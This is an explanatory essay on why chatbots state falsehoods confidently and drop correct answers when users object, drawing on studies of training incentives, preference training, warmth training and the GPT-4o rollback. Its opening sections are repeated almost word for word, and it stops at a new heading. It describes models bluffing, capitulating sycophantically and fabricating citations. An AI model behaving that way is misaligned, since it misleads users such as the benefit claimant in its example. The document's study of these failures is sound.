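# Confident errors and reversals under pushback: whether chatbots can be trusted to advise

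## What counts as a false answer, a change of stance and justified trust

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language. People ask them questions that they might otherwise take to a doctor, a lawyer or a benefits office. But chatbots sometimes state false things with confidence, and they sometimes drop a correct answer because the user objects. Both failures limit how far anyone should rely on their replies.

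### How a chatbot produces an answer

The part of a chatbot that writes the replies is a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from a vast quantity of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers, describes how developers build one. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and the training process adjusts its internal settings until it is good at predicting which words are likely to come next. Likely sentences are often true, but not always. Post-training then refines the model. It includes preference training, which adjusts the model towards replies that people, or a model of people's ratings, score highly. It also includes training that rewards answers a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. Researchers trace both confident errors and reversals under pushback partly to these stages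 of training.

The product that the public uses contains more than a model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that joins several models, such as GPT-5, to a chat window, web access and other software. An operator, such as a council that runs a chatbot on its website, can write a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the conversation begins. The operator can also add retrieval, in which software fetches documents for the model to base its answer on. Without retrieval, the model has only what it learned in training, and a benefit rule may have changed since then.

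Many current models also have a reasoning setting, which controls how much intermediate working they produce before replying and can completely change results. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles and then had a scripted user push a wrong answer for three turns. On puzzles where it takes many clues to refute the wrong answer, two models ended up adopting it in 19.2% and 12.5% of conversations with reasoning switched off, and in none at maximum reasoning. The experiment used no system prompt, so its results describe the bare models, not the assistants that companies build on them. Two studies of what looks like the same chatbot may therefore not be comparable if their reasoning settings or system prompts differ.

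### Four events in one conversation

In an invented example, a council offers a heating grant to any household with savings below £10,000, whether or not its members have jobs. The form must reach the council by 31 March. Maria works part-time, has £6,000 in the bank and asks a chatbot whether she qualifies. It replies that she doesn't, because the grant is only for people who are out of work. She pastes in a paragraph from the council's website, which states that people in work can claim, and the chatbot apologises and says she qualifies. She then asks when the form is due, and it correctly answers 31 March. She types, "That's wrong. I'm sure it's the end of April." The chatbot apologises again, thanks her for the correction and confirms 30 April. Maria posts the form on 12 April and doesn't get the grant because she has missed the deadline.

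The false answer is the statement that only people out of work can claim. The flat "no" adds a separate fault, false confidence. If the reply had been "probably not, but I am unsure how the rules treat part-time work", it would have been just as wrong, but Maria would have had a reason to look the rule up. Confidence can also be false when the answer is right, as when a chatbot states a lucky guess as a certainty. A wrong statement without any signal of doubt is a confident false answer, which much of the literature calls a hallucination.

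Maria's two objections are both pushback, which means any objection to an answer, with or without a reason. The switch from "no" to "yes" is a correction, meaning that a correct answer replaced a wrong one after pushback. The switch from March to April is a capitulation, meaning that a wrong answer replaced a correct one after pushback that gave no good reason. Papers also call this "caving", "collapse" or "regressive sycophancy". The two switches look alike to Maria, since each consists of an apology and a plain statement. She would need to know the rules to tell them apart, and she came to the chatbot because she didn't know them.

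### Errors, bluffs and abstentions

A chatbot that lacks an answer can abstain instead of guessing, which means replying "I don't know" or declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Bluffs like these tend to name an exact day, which signals confidence, whereas an honest answer might be "sometime in autumn".

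Kalai and colleagues also distinguish errors about the outside world from errors that contradict the user's own prompt. In ten trials, the same model answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, although the word was in the prompt. This kind of error matters for public services because retrieval does not rule it out. An answer can contradict the right leaflet even when the leaflet is in the model's input.

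In *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers), Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) argue that tests should measure abstention as well as correctness. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model did not answer correctly that it got wrong instead of abstaining. (Partly correct answers also count in the total, but not as wrong.) Suppose one model gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 24 wrong and abstains on 6. Its hallucination rate is 24 out of 30, or 80%. Another gets 50 right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 40, for a rate of 10 out of 50, or 20%. The 80% rate means that the first model usually gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, even though it got only 24 of the 100 questions wrong.

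### When an answer ought to move

The chatbot was right to drop its answer about part-time work when the council's own text contradicted it. If it had kept that answer, Maria would never have applied. Whether a change of mind is a fault in an adviser, human or otherwise, depends on its cause.

In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) turn this into two conditions. Pressure independence means that, given the same evidence, the answer stays the same whether or not the user insists or claims authority. Evidence responsiveness means that the answer differs when the evidence points the other way. A sound adviser needs both, since a model that ignored everything users typed would meet the first condition but fail the second. In their medical example, a user who explains how the body absorbs and clears a drug is supplying evidence, while one who writes "As a doctor, you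 should agree with me" is applying pressure.

This distinction is harder to apply in practice because a person's word alone is sometimes evidence. If Maria says only "that's wrong", the chatbot should give her objection a lot of weight when it is about her savings, which she knows better than anyone, and very little when it is about the council's closing date, which she is poorly placed to know.

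*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues for judging a change of stance by the support available at the time. The outcome therefore doesn't settle whether the change was reasonable. If the council's web page had been out of date, a chatbot that relied on it would have been wrong but not foolish. Giving way to Maria's hunch about April would have been bad practice even if the hunch had happened to be right. For the same reason, a high count of corrections is not proof of good judgement, because a chatbot that yields to everybody will also yield to users who are right.

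The same paper shows how a low rate of giving way can mislead. Its experiment added a suggested answer to factual questions and varied the source of the suggestion. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%, which makes Opus look like a much sounder adviser. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, the figures were 27% and 98%. But half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, so giving way would have corrected those errors. I would not want a benefits office to rely on a model that rejects most suggestions whatever their source, as Opus did, or one that accepts most of them, as Sonnet did.

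## What counts as a false answer, a change of stance and justified trust

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that answer questions and converse in ordinary language. People ask them questions they might otherwise take to a doctor, a lawyer or a benefits office. Two failures limit how far anyone should rely on the replies. Chatbots sometimes state false things with confidence, and they sometimes drop a correct answer because the user objects.

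### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot's replies come from a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from a vast amount of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers, describes how developers build one. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and the training process adjusts its internal settings until it is good at predicting which words are likely to follow the words so far. A likely sentence is often true, but not always. Post-training then refines the model, partly through preference training, which adjusts it towards replies that people, or a model of people's ratings, score highly. It also rewards correct answers in areas where a computer can check them, such as mathematics and programming. Researchers trace both confident errors and reversals under pushback partly to these stages of training.

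The product the public uses is more than a model. ChatGPT, for example, joins several models, including GPT-5, to a chat window, web access and other software. An operator, such as a council that runs a chatbot on its website, can write a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the conversation begins. The operator can also add retrieval, in which software fetches documents for the model to base its answer on. Without retrieval, the model relies on what it learned in training, and a benefit rule may have changed since then.

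Many current models also have a setting for how much intermediate reasoning they produce before replying, and it can change results greatly. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles and then had a scripted user push a wrong answer for three turns. On puzzles where it takes many clues to refute the wrong answer, two models ended up adopting it in 19.2% and 12.5% of conversations with reasoning switched off, and in none at maximum reasoning. The experiment used no system prompt, so its results describe the bare models and not the assistants that companies build on them. Two studies that appear to test the same chatbot may therefore differ in the reasoning setting or system prompt they used.

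### Four events in one conversation

In an invented example, a council offers a heating grant to any household with savings below £10,000, whether or not its members have jobs. The form must reach the council by 31 March. Maria works part-time, has £6,000 in the bank and asks a chatbot whether she qualifies. It replies that she doesn't, because the grant is only for people who are out of work. She pastes in a paragraph from the council's website, which states that people in work can claim. The chatbot apologises and says she qualifies. She asks when the form is due and gets the right date, 31 March. She replies, "That's wrong, I'm sure it's the end of April." The chatbot apologises again, thanks her for the correction and confirms 30 April. Maria posts the form on 12 April, after the real deadline, and doesn't get the grant.

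The false answer is the statement that only people out of work can claim. The flat "no" adds a separate fault, false confidence. If the chatbot had replied "probably not, but I am unsure how the rules treat part-time work", it would have been just as wrong, but Maria would have had a reason to look up the rule. Confidence can also be false when the answer is right, if the chatbot states a lucky guess as a certainty. A wrong statement with no sign of doubt is a confident false answer, which much of the literature calls a hallucination.

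Pushback means any objection to an answer, with or without a reason, so both of Maria's objections count. The switch from "no" to "yes" is a correction, meaning that a correct answer replaced a wrong one after pushback. The switch from March to April is a capitulation, meaning that a wrong answer replaced a correct one after pushback that gave no good reason. Papers also call this "caving", "collapse" or "regressive sycophancy". The two switches look alike on Maria's screen because each consists of an apology and a plain statement. She can't tell which is the correction without knowing the rules, and she came to the chatbot because she didn't know them.

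### Errors, bluffs and abstentions

A chatbot that doesn't know an answer can abstain, which means replying "I don't know" or declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Instead of abstaining, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Bluffs like these tend to name an exact day, which signals confidence, when an honest answer might be "sometime in autumn".

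Kalai and colleagues also separate errors about the outside world from errors that contradict the user's own prompt. When they asked the same model how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "two" or "three" in all ten trials, although the word was in the prompt. This kind of error matters for public services because a model can retrieve the right leaflet and still contradict it.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, argue that benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers) should measure abstention as well as correctness. The current version of their benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, includes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not answer correctly. Those questions include abstentions and partly correct answers. Suppose one model gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 24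 wrong and abstains on 6. Its hallucination rate is 24 out of 30, or 80%. Another gets 50 right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 40, for a rate of 10 out of 50, or 20%. The first model answered only 24 of the 100 questions wrongly, but its 80% rate means that when it lacks the correct answer, it usually gives a wrong one instead of abstaining.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a chatbot answers 100 questions about benefits, giving 50 answers with 80% confidence and 50 with 60%, and gets 40 of the first group and 30 of the second right, it is perfectly calibrated but has still made 30 mistakes. A rival that also gets 70 right but claims 95% confidence every time is equally accurate, but its calibration is off by 25 points. Someone with time to check only half of the answers can check the calibrated chatbot's 60% group and catch 20 of the 30 mistakes.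 Because the rival gives every answer the same confidence, she has to pick which ones to check at random and can expect to catch 15. Chatbots rarely attach percentages to their replies, so users usually have to judge confidence from tone and precision.

### When an answer ought to move

The chatbot was right to drop its answer about part-time work. If it had stuck to that answer despite the council's own text, Maria would never have applied. Whether an adviser is right to change an answer depends on what caused the change.

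Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, turn this into two conditions. Pressure independence means that, given the same evidence, the answer stays the same whether or not the user insists or claims authority. Evidence responsiveness means that the answer differs when the evidence points the other way. A sound adviser needs both, since a model that ignored everything users typed would meet the first condition but would also ignore any evidence they gave. In the paper's medical example, a user who explains how the body absorbs and clears a drug is supplying evidence, while one who writes "As a doctor, you should agree with me" is applying pressure.

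In practice the distinction is less clear, because a person's word alone is sometimes evidence. If Maria says "that's wrong" when the chatbot misstates her savings, her objection should count for a great deal, because she is the best authority on them. The same objection to the closing date should count for very little, because she is a poor authority on the council's deadlines.

The outcome also doesn't settle whether a change was reasonable. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a change should be judged by the support available at the time. If the council's web page had been out of date, a chatbot that relied on it would have made a reasonable mistake. Giving way to Maria's hunch about April would have been bad practice even if the hunch had happened to be right. A high count of corrections is therefore not proof of good judgement,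 because a chatbot that yields to everybody will also yield to users who are right.

A low rate of giving way can also mislead, because the model may be rejecting correct suggestions. Shapira and colleagues inserted a suggested answer into factual questions and varied its source. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions that the model had got wrong. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When it came from an apparently trustworthy source, such as a textbook or an expert, the rates were 27% for Opus and 98% for Sonnet. Neither pattern would serve a benefits office well, since Opus rejected most suggestions even from apparently trustworthy sources and Sonnet accepted most of them even from users.

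Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can give in to a user. It flips when it drops an answer that it reliably reaches if nobody objects, and it defers when it follows a confident user on a problem it cannot solve. A flip deprives the user of a good answer, whereas a model that defers probably had none to give and would have done better to abstain.

Capitulation is one form of sycophancy, which means sacrificing accuracy or sound judgement to fit an answer to the user's views or wishes. A chatbot can be sycophantic without any objection from the user, for example by praising a hopeless appeal letter. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) excludes politeness, warmth and genuine agreement, and counts agreement as sycophantic when it replaces independent judgement or a needed correction.

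Researchers have not settled on one definition of sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Almost all the experts (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but the group disagreed about which behaviours qualify, especially softened feedback and a comforting tone. Different definitions can produce opposite rankings. The benchmark *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) counts any change of answer after a rebuttal as sycophantic, and it ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covers. ELEPHANT, which looks for flattery and validation in open-ended advice, ranks Gemini as the least sycophantic. About three quarters of the sycophancy that *SycEval* found consisted of wrong answers becoming right.

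### Trust that people state, act on and have reason for

Stated trust is what people tell a researcher about their trust in a chatbot, and reliance is the trust they act on. Neither shows how much trust the chatbot deserves. Justified trust matches how reliable the system is on the task in hand. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025) treats trustworthiness as a property of a system in relation to a particular task, and trust as something the user has. A chatbot may deserve trust to summarise a letter from the council, but not to supply a deadline that the letter leaves out.

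People can say they trust a chatbot more even when it has not become more reliable. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026), 224 people discussed driverless cars with a chatbot. They trusted it more when it shifted its position towards theirs in a neutral tone, but less when it made the same shift while complimenting them.

Overreliance is acting on a wrong answer that the user should have checked or rejected, as Maria did in April. It resembles automation bias, the tendency to lean on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. However, lowering trust does not solve the problem. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) uses "undertrust" to mean caution that keeps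 people from getting useful help, and *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) warns that lower trust may lead people to avoid the systems altogether instead of choosing better when to rely on them.

People who look for health information usually cannot verify a chatbot's answer, as *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* points out, so their real decision may be whether to ask it at all. Maria cannot verify an answer either, but she can see how sure it sounds and whether it changes when she asks again. If every answer sounds equally sure, the tone doesn't help her judge which ones are right. If the chatbot changes its answers when users object, asking again may only return her own guess with the chatbot's authority added. Asking "Are you sure?" is useful only if the chatbot keeps right answers more often than wrong ones. Consistency is worth little without accuracy, since a chatbot could wrongly say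 every day that only people out of work can claim.

Relying on an answer can be justified even when nobody can check it at the time. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) grades a recommendation by whether its support holds under none, some or all of the ways of filling in the details of the case, or extends beyond the case. For example, "You qualify" has weak support if it holds only if Maria has no partner with savings.

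### What each kind of study can show

Theory can show that a model trained in a certain way must make errors, and why, but not how often a particular product gets housing law wrong. Benchmarks give error rates for many models on the same questions. Their results often overstate how useful a model is in practice, because tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the evaluation gap. In pushback experiments, a scripted user objects to the model's answer. Researchers can keep the question the same and change only the objection, which isolates what changed the answer. But the scripted user won't look up a leaflet or give up in frustration, as a real person might, unless the researchers write that into the script.

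Experiments that randomly assign users to different chatbot behaviours can show whether the behaviour caused a difference in trust or action. However, they often cover one short session on one topic, and a questionnaire at the end measures stated trust, not reliance. In audits, researchers put realistic questions to products that the public uses, and experts grade the replies. Audits give the closest estimate of the error rate a user would meet, but only for the products and weeks tested, and they cannot show what a user would have done with the answers. A case report, such as a news story or a tribunal ruling, can establish that a real person acted on a wrong answer and what harm followed. It cannot show how often this happens, because nobody has counted the conversations that went well.

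## Theory and training evidence: why models guess and why they give way

A chatbot may state a falsehood that it learned from its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that even if that text contained no errors, a base model, which has only been pre-trained, should still produce some. They then argue that the way developers score models causes confident errors to persist through post-training. *Nature* published a reviewed version of the work as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The claim about scoring is an argument about incentives, not a theorem, so a reader can doubt it and still accept the result about base models.

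### Facts without a pattern

A model can avoid all factual errors by replying "I don't know" to everything or by reciting documents from error-free training text. But neither kind of model has learned to write new sentences the way people do, which is the aim of pre-training. The theorem concerns models that have learned this reasonably well.

The proof treats writing as a harder version of sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training source and half false ones drawn at random. A language model can serve as the sorter: a statement counts as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate in writing is at least

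2 × (error rate in sorting) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

where δ is the gap between the probability that the model puts on statements above the threshold and the probability that real text puts on them. A false statement above the threshold is a sorting mistake, and the model will write it at least twice as often as it turns up in the pile. A true statement below the threshold is a sorting mistake too. If δ is small, the model puts about as much probability below the threshold as real text does. Each true statement down there can take only a sliver of that probability, so most of the rest goes to false ones.

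For birthdays the middle term is nearly zero, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Sorting is easy where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling. But no rule connects a person to a birthday, so a model that has not seen the date cannot tell the true one from the others.

How often that happens depends on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts do, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share is a way to estimate how much the training text left out, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing, because nobody can count the missing facts directly. The facts the model gets wrong are therefore not necessarily the ones that appeared once. Similarly, if a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, roughly a fifth of her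 next sightings will be of species new to her.

Country capitals appear so often in training data that the minimum possible error rate on them is zero, and models rarely get them wrong. By the same reasoning, a chatbot should be fairly reliable on a national pension age that thousands of pages repeat. Without retrieval, it is weakest on local details such as the closing date of one council's heating grant, which may appear on a single page.

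The floor does not account for every confident error. Authors and publishers repeat the details of books and articles in many places, so few references should appear only once in the training text, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor fit between the model and the task. They also attribute the miscounted Ds in DEEPSEEK to poor fit, since the model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Reasoning can correct that kind of mistake, but it cannot supply a birthday missing from the training text.

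The theorem also allows a model to make fewer errors if δ grows. This term measures a kind of calibration, but it concerns the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of text, not the confidence it expresses to a user. An earlier proof, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), noted that post-training lowers the rate of false statements but worsens this kind of calibration. A chatbot that declined to give any birthday it had not learned would be a better adviser, even though it would be badly calibrated in this technical sense.

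### Scoring that pays for guesses

Post-training removes many errors, including common misconceptions, but confident guessing persists. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the tests developers use to compare models. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for abstaining and one gives partial credit. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

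They propose an old remedy from school examinations. The examiner picks a confidence threshold t, gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). Multiplying that by (1 − t) gives p − t, so answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if p is greater than t.

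With t at 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly prints 2.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it does better to abstain.

| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

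Many earlier tests penalised errors. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, so that a model can guess when a guess is harmless and abstain when it isn't. They tried this on 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered accuracy for all four models, with GPT-5 falling from 0.49 to 0.42. When the question stated a penalty of one point per error, the safeguard raised all four models' scores, with GPT-5 rising from 0.18 to 0.30. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the safeguard scored below zero, so it would have done better to answer "I don't know" to every question.

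The experiment shows that a developer who looks only at accuracy has a reason to reject a safeguard that works. It did not involve retraining any model under a different scoring scheme, so it is still an inference that accuracy scores are why the chatbots people use still bluff. The authors also acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty, and that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining leaves no room for a useful hedge such as "I would guess".

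### Objections to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject this account entirely. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, only continues patterns of words and has no representation of what information it has. In their view, it therefore does not choose guessing over abstaining, and rewarding abstention merely teaches it another phrase to produce. As evidence, they tested a "Licensing Oracle", an outside program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail. They report that it stopped every false answer.

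Kalai and colleagues had already answered the claim that such errors are inevitable by pointing out that a model can abstain. To show that this is possible, they describe a program that uses a list of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This is correct but not very reassuring, because nobody wants a chatbot that limited. Their paper also cites theoretical work which finds that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or be unable to produce some valid ones.

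Still, the architectural objection is too strong. In the SimpleQA experiment, models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, which is hard to reconcile with the view that incentives affect only style. The success of an outside checker also does not show that no other method could work. But the objection is right on a practical point, because teaching a model to abstain more often does not ensure that it abstains on the right questions.

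*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested the incentive account more directly, with mixed results. Naboulsi registered his predictions in advance, then put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models from different stages of training. Fabrication of citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for sources sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the original base models, and asking only for a longer answer did not account for the difference.

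These results all fit the idea that training rewards answers that look well supported. But Naboulsi also predicted that the rise would be steepest on the questions where inventing a source is most tempting, and it wasn't. Instruction-following could explain the rest, since a model that has learned to follow instructions will produce citations when asked. His automated judge also sometimes failed to find works that exist, which inflates the fabrication rates. He concludes "possibly, but not proven", and notes that settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

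### How raters' preferences turn into agreement

Tests involve no user, so test scores cannot explain why a model would drop a correct answer to suit one. Researchers have looked mainly to preference training for an explanation. Sharma, Tong and colleagues linked sycophancy to preference training in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They documented sycophancy in several assistants and found that, after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities, raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs. This is good evidence of what raters prefer, but it does not show that training on those preferences makes a model give way.

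*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of preference training, would make a model more sycophantic. (A different team ran the experiment with suggested answers.) Developers first collect pairs of replies and ask people which they prefer. They use these choices to build a reward model, a program that scores replies so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other. In the idealised version of training that the paper analyses, each reply's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Here r is the reply's score and β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

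Suppose, as an invented example, that a base model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and agreeing replies score one point higher than correcting ones. Training raises the share of agreeing replies to about 40% with β at 1, and to about 65% with β at 2. If agreeing replies scored one point lower, training with β at 1 would cut their share to about 8%. The optimisation only amplifies a bias already in the reward. Its effect also depends on how often the base model agrees to begin with. One that agreed only 0.1% of the time would reach just 0.7% at β = 2, so a model that assigns a high probability to a fact should rarely abandon it when a user disputes it.

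Raters' bias toward replies that agree with the user may come from finding those replies kinder or from sharing the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the replies, but they have not tested this.

Whether the reward favours agreement also depends on the average strength of raters' preferences, measured in log-odds, so a majority preferring agreement is not enough. Suppose raters favour the agreeing reply by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten and the correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth. The tenth pair outweighs the other nine (9 × 0.41 − 4.60 is below zero), and the reward leans slightly towards correction. A few comparisons in which the error is glaring can therefore shift the reward considerably towards correction.

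The team used publicly available reward models to score replies to factual questions in which the user had stated a wrong belief. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, and the correcting replies scored higher on the rest, so preference training does not always reward flattery.

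They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common on questions where the reward tended to favour it, and less common on the others. This experiment supports the mechanism, although it selected among a model's replies rather than retraining the model. The model was also more sycophantic after full preference training than before it, but that comparison doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

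### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI said that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the combined changes had weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The update did well on the usual automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, though some expert testers said that it felt slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update on 25 April and began to roll it back three days later, after the model had become noticeably more flattering.

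Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation, that the update gave too much weight to short-term feedback, as consistent with their analysis, and it is. But the update combined several changes, and the public has no version of the model that differs only in the thumbs-up signal. The explanation is therefore still an inference, though OpenAI has far better access to the evidence than anyone else. The failure of the tests is clearer. OpenAI had good reason to check for sycophancy, yet it approved a sycophantic model because its release tests covered other things and its trial users were satisfied.

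### What warmth training changed

A controlled experiment at the Oxford Internet Institute comes closer to isolating a cause. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, collected 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer tone without changing the facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies, and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, disinformation and medicine.

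The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four kinds of question, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The gap widened to 11 points when the user's message included a wrong belief ("I think the answer is London"), and to 11.9 points when the message expressed sadness. This is a problem for an advice service, whose users often write when something has gone wrong.

The controls make this persuasive. Three of the models were also trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and their error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so retraining itself did not cause the warm models' extra errors. The shorter length of the warm replies explained only a small part of the gap. On standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as before, except for the smallest one on the knowledge test,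 so a developer who ran only those tests would have noticed little. Telling a model to be warm in its system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect, which matters to any council that writes "be friendly and supportive" into its chatbot's instructions.

Ibrahim and colleagues gave the models examples to copy and used no raters or reward model, so preference training is not the only way to produce sycophancy. It may not be needed at all if warm human writing already tends to soften the truth, an explanation they suggest but have not tested. They also tried only one way of training for warmth, on models that had already been released. A company that trained for warmth and accuracy together might avoid the trade-off.

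### Whether the right answer survives inside the model

When a model drops a correct answer under pressure, it may have lost the answer or only stopped giving it. Researchers can look for the difference in the numbers that pass between the network's layers. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, as does *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), which reports that different sycophantic behaviours have separate internal signatures. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) summarises this research as showing that the correct answer often remains in the intermediate layers even when the final reply abandons it. This doesn't help Maria, who sees only the reply, but it is evidence against the idea that a model which gives way has always been persuaded.

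Lee tested four small open models by asking them multiple-choice questions and then objecting, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers it had given with at least 90% confidence, and OLMo-2 7B abandoned 12.8%. Doubt about the answer therefore cannot fully explain why models give way.

The model's internal state before the objection also gave some indication of which right answers it would drop. Lee trained a simple classifier on that state to predict these reversals, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-4B with room for a full reply, confidence alone scored 0.797, and confidence together with the internal state scored 0.841. The improvement was modest, and one of the four runs showed none.

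Lee also asked whether models drop right answers and repair wrong ones because of a single tendency to change. A classifier trained only on wrong answers, some kept and some repaired, could predict which right answers a model would drop, but only when he cut the replies short. When the models had room to finish their reasoning, the classifier added nothing to what confidence already predicted. This finding comes from models far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, and from a single wording of the objection.

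### One cause or two

Not knowing the answer is at least one cause of both confident guessing and giving way. Yang and colleagues found that, on their hardest logic puzzles, models with reasoning switched off gave in to the user in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could not solve and 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could. The mathematics of preference training also suggests this, because if a model hardly ever agrees with a falsehood, there is almost no such agreement for the reward to amplify.

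Ignorance does not explain the rest of the reversals, because models also abandon answers that they could reach. Lee's models dropped about one in eight or nine of the right answers they had been most confident of, well above the 3.5% that Yang and colleagues found for solvable puzzles. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Lee tested small, compressed models on exam questions and only expressed doubt, while Yang and colleagues tested much larger models against a user who named a wrong answer.

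Guessing and giving way are also rewarded differently. Accuracy scoring favours a guess even when no user has expressed a view, whereas raters who prefer agreement can lead a model to abandon an answer it would otherwise get right. A penalty for wrong answers would discourage a model from guessing someone's birthday, but it would not teach the model to keep a correct answer under pushback unless the test also included a user who objects.

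Warmth training is the only intervention described here that made both problems worse in a controlled comparison. Most of the 11-point gap seen when users expressed a wrong belief was also present when they expressed none, so the warm models had become less accurate in general as well as somewhat more agreeable. It is not known why a change of tone would do both.

When someone asks about a benefit, a model may be prone to both guessing and giving way on the same fact. For example, it is likely to have missed a closing date in training if the date appears on only one web page. Even if it did learn the date, it may have learned it so weakly that a user who sounds sure can get it to accept a different one.

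## Benchmark evidence: how often models answer wrongly instead of saying they do not know

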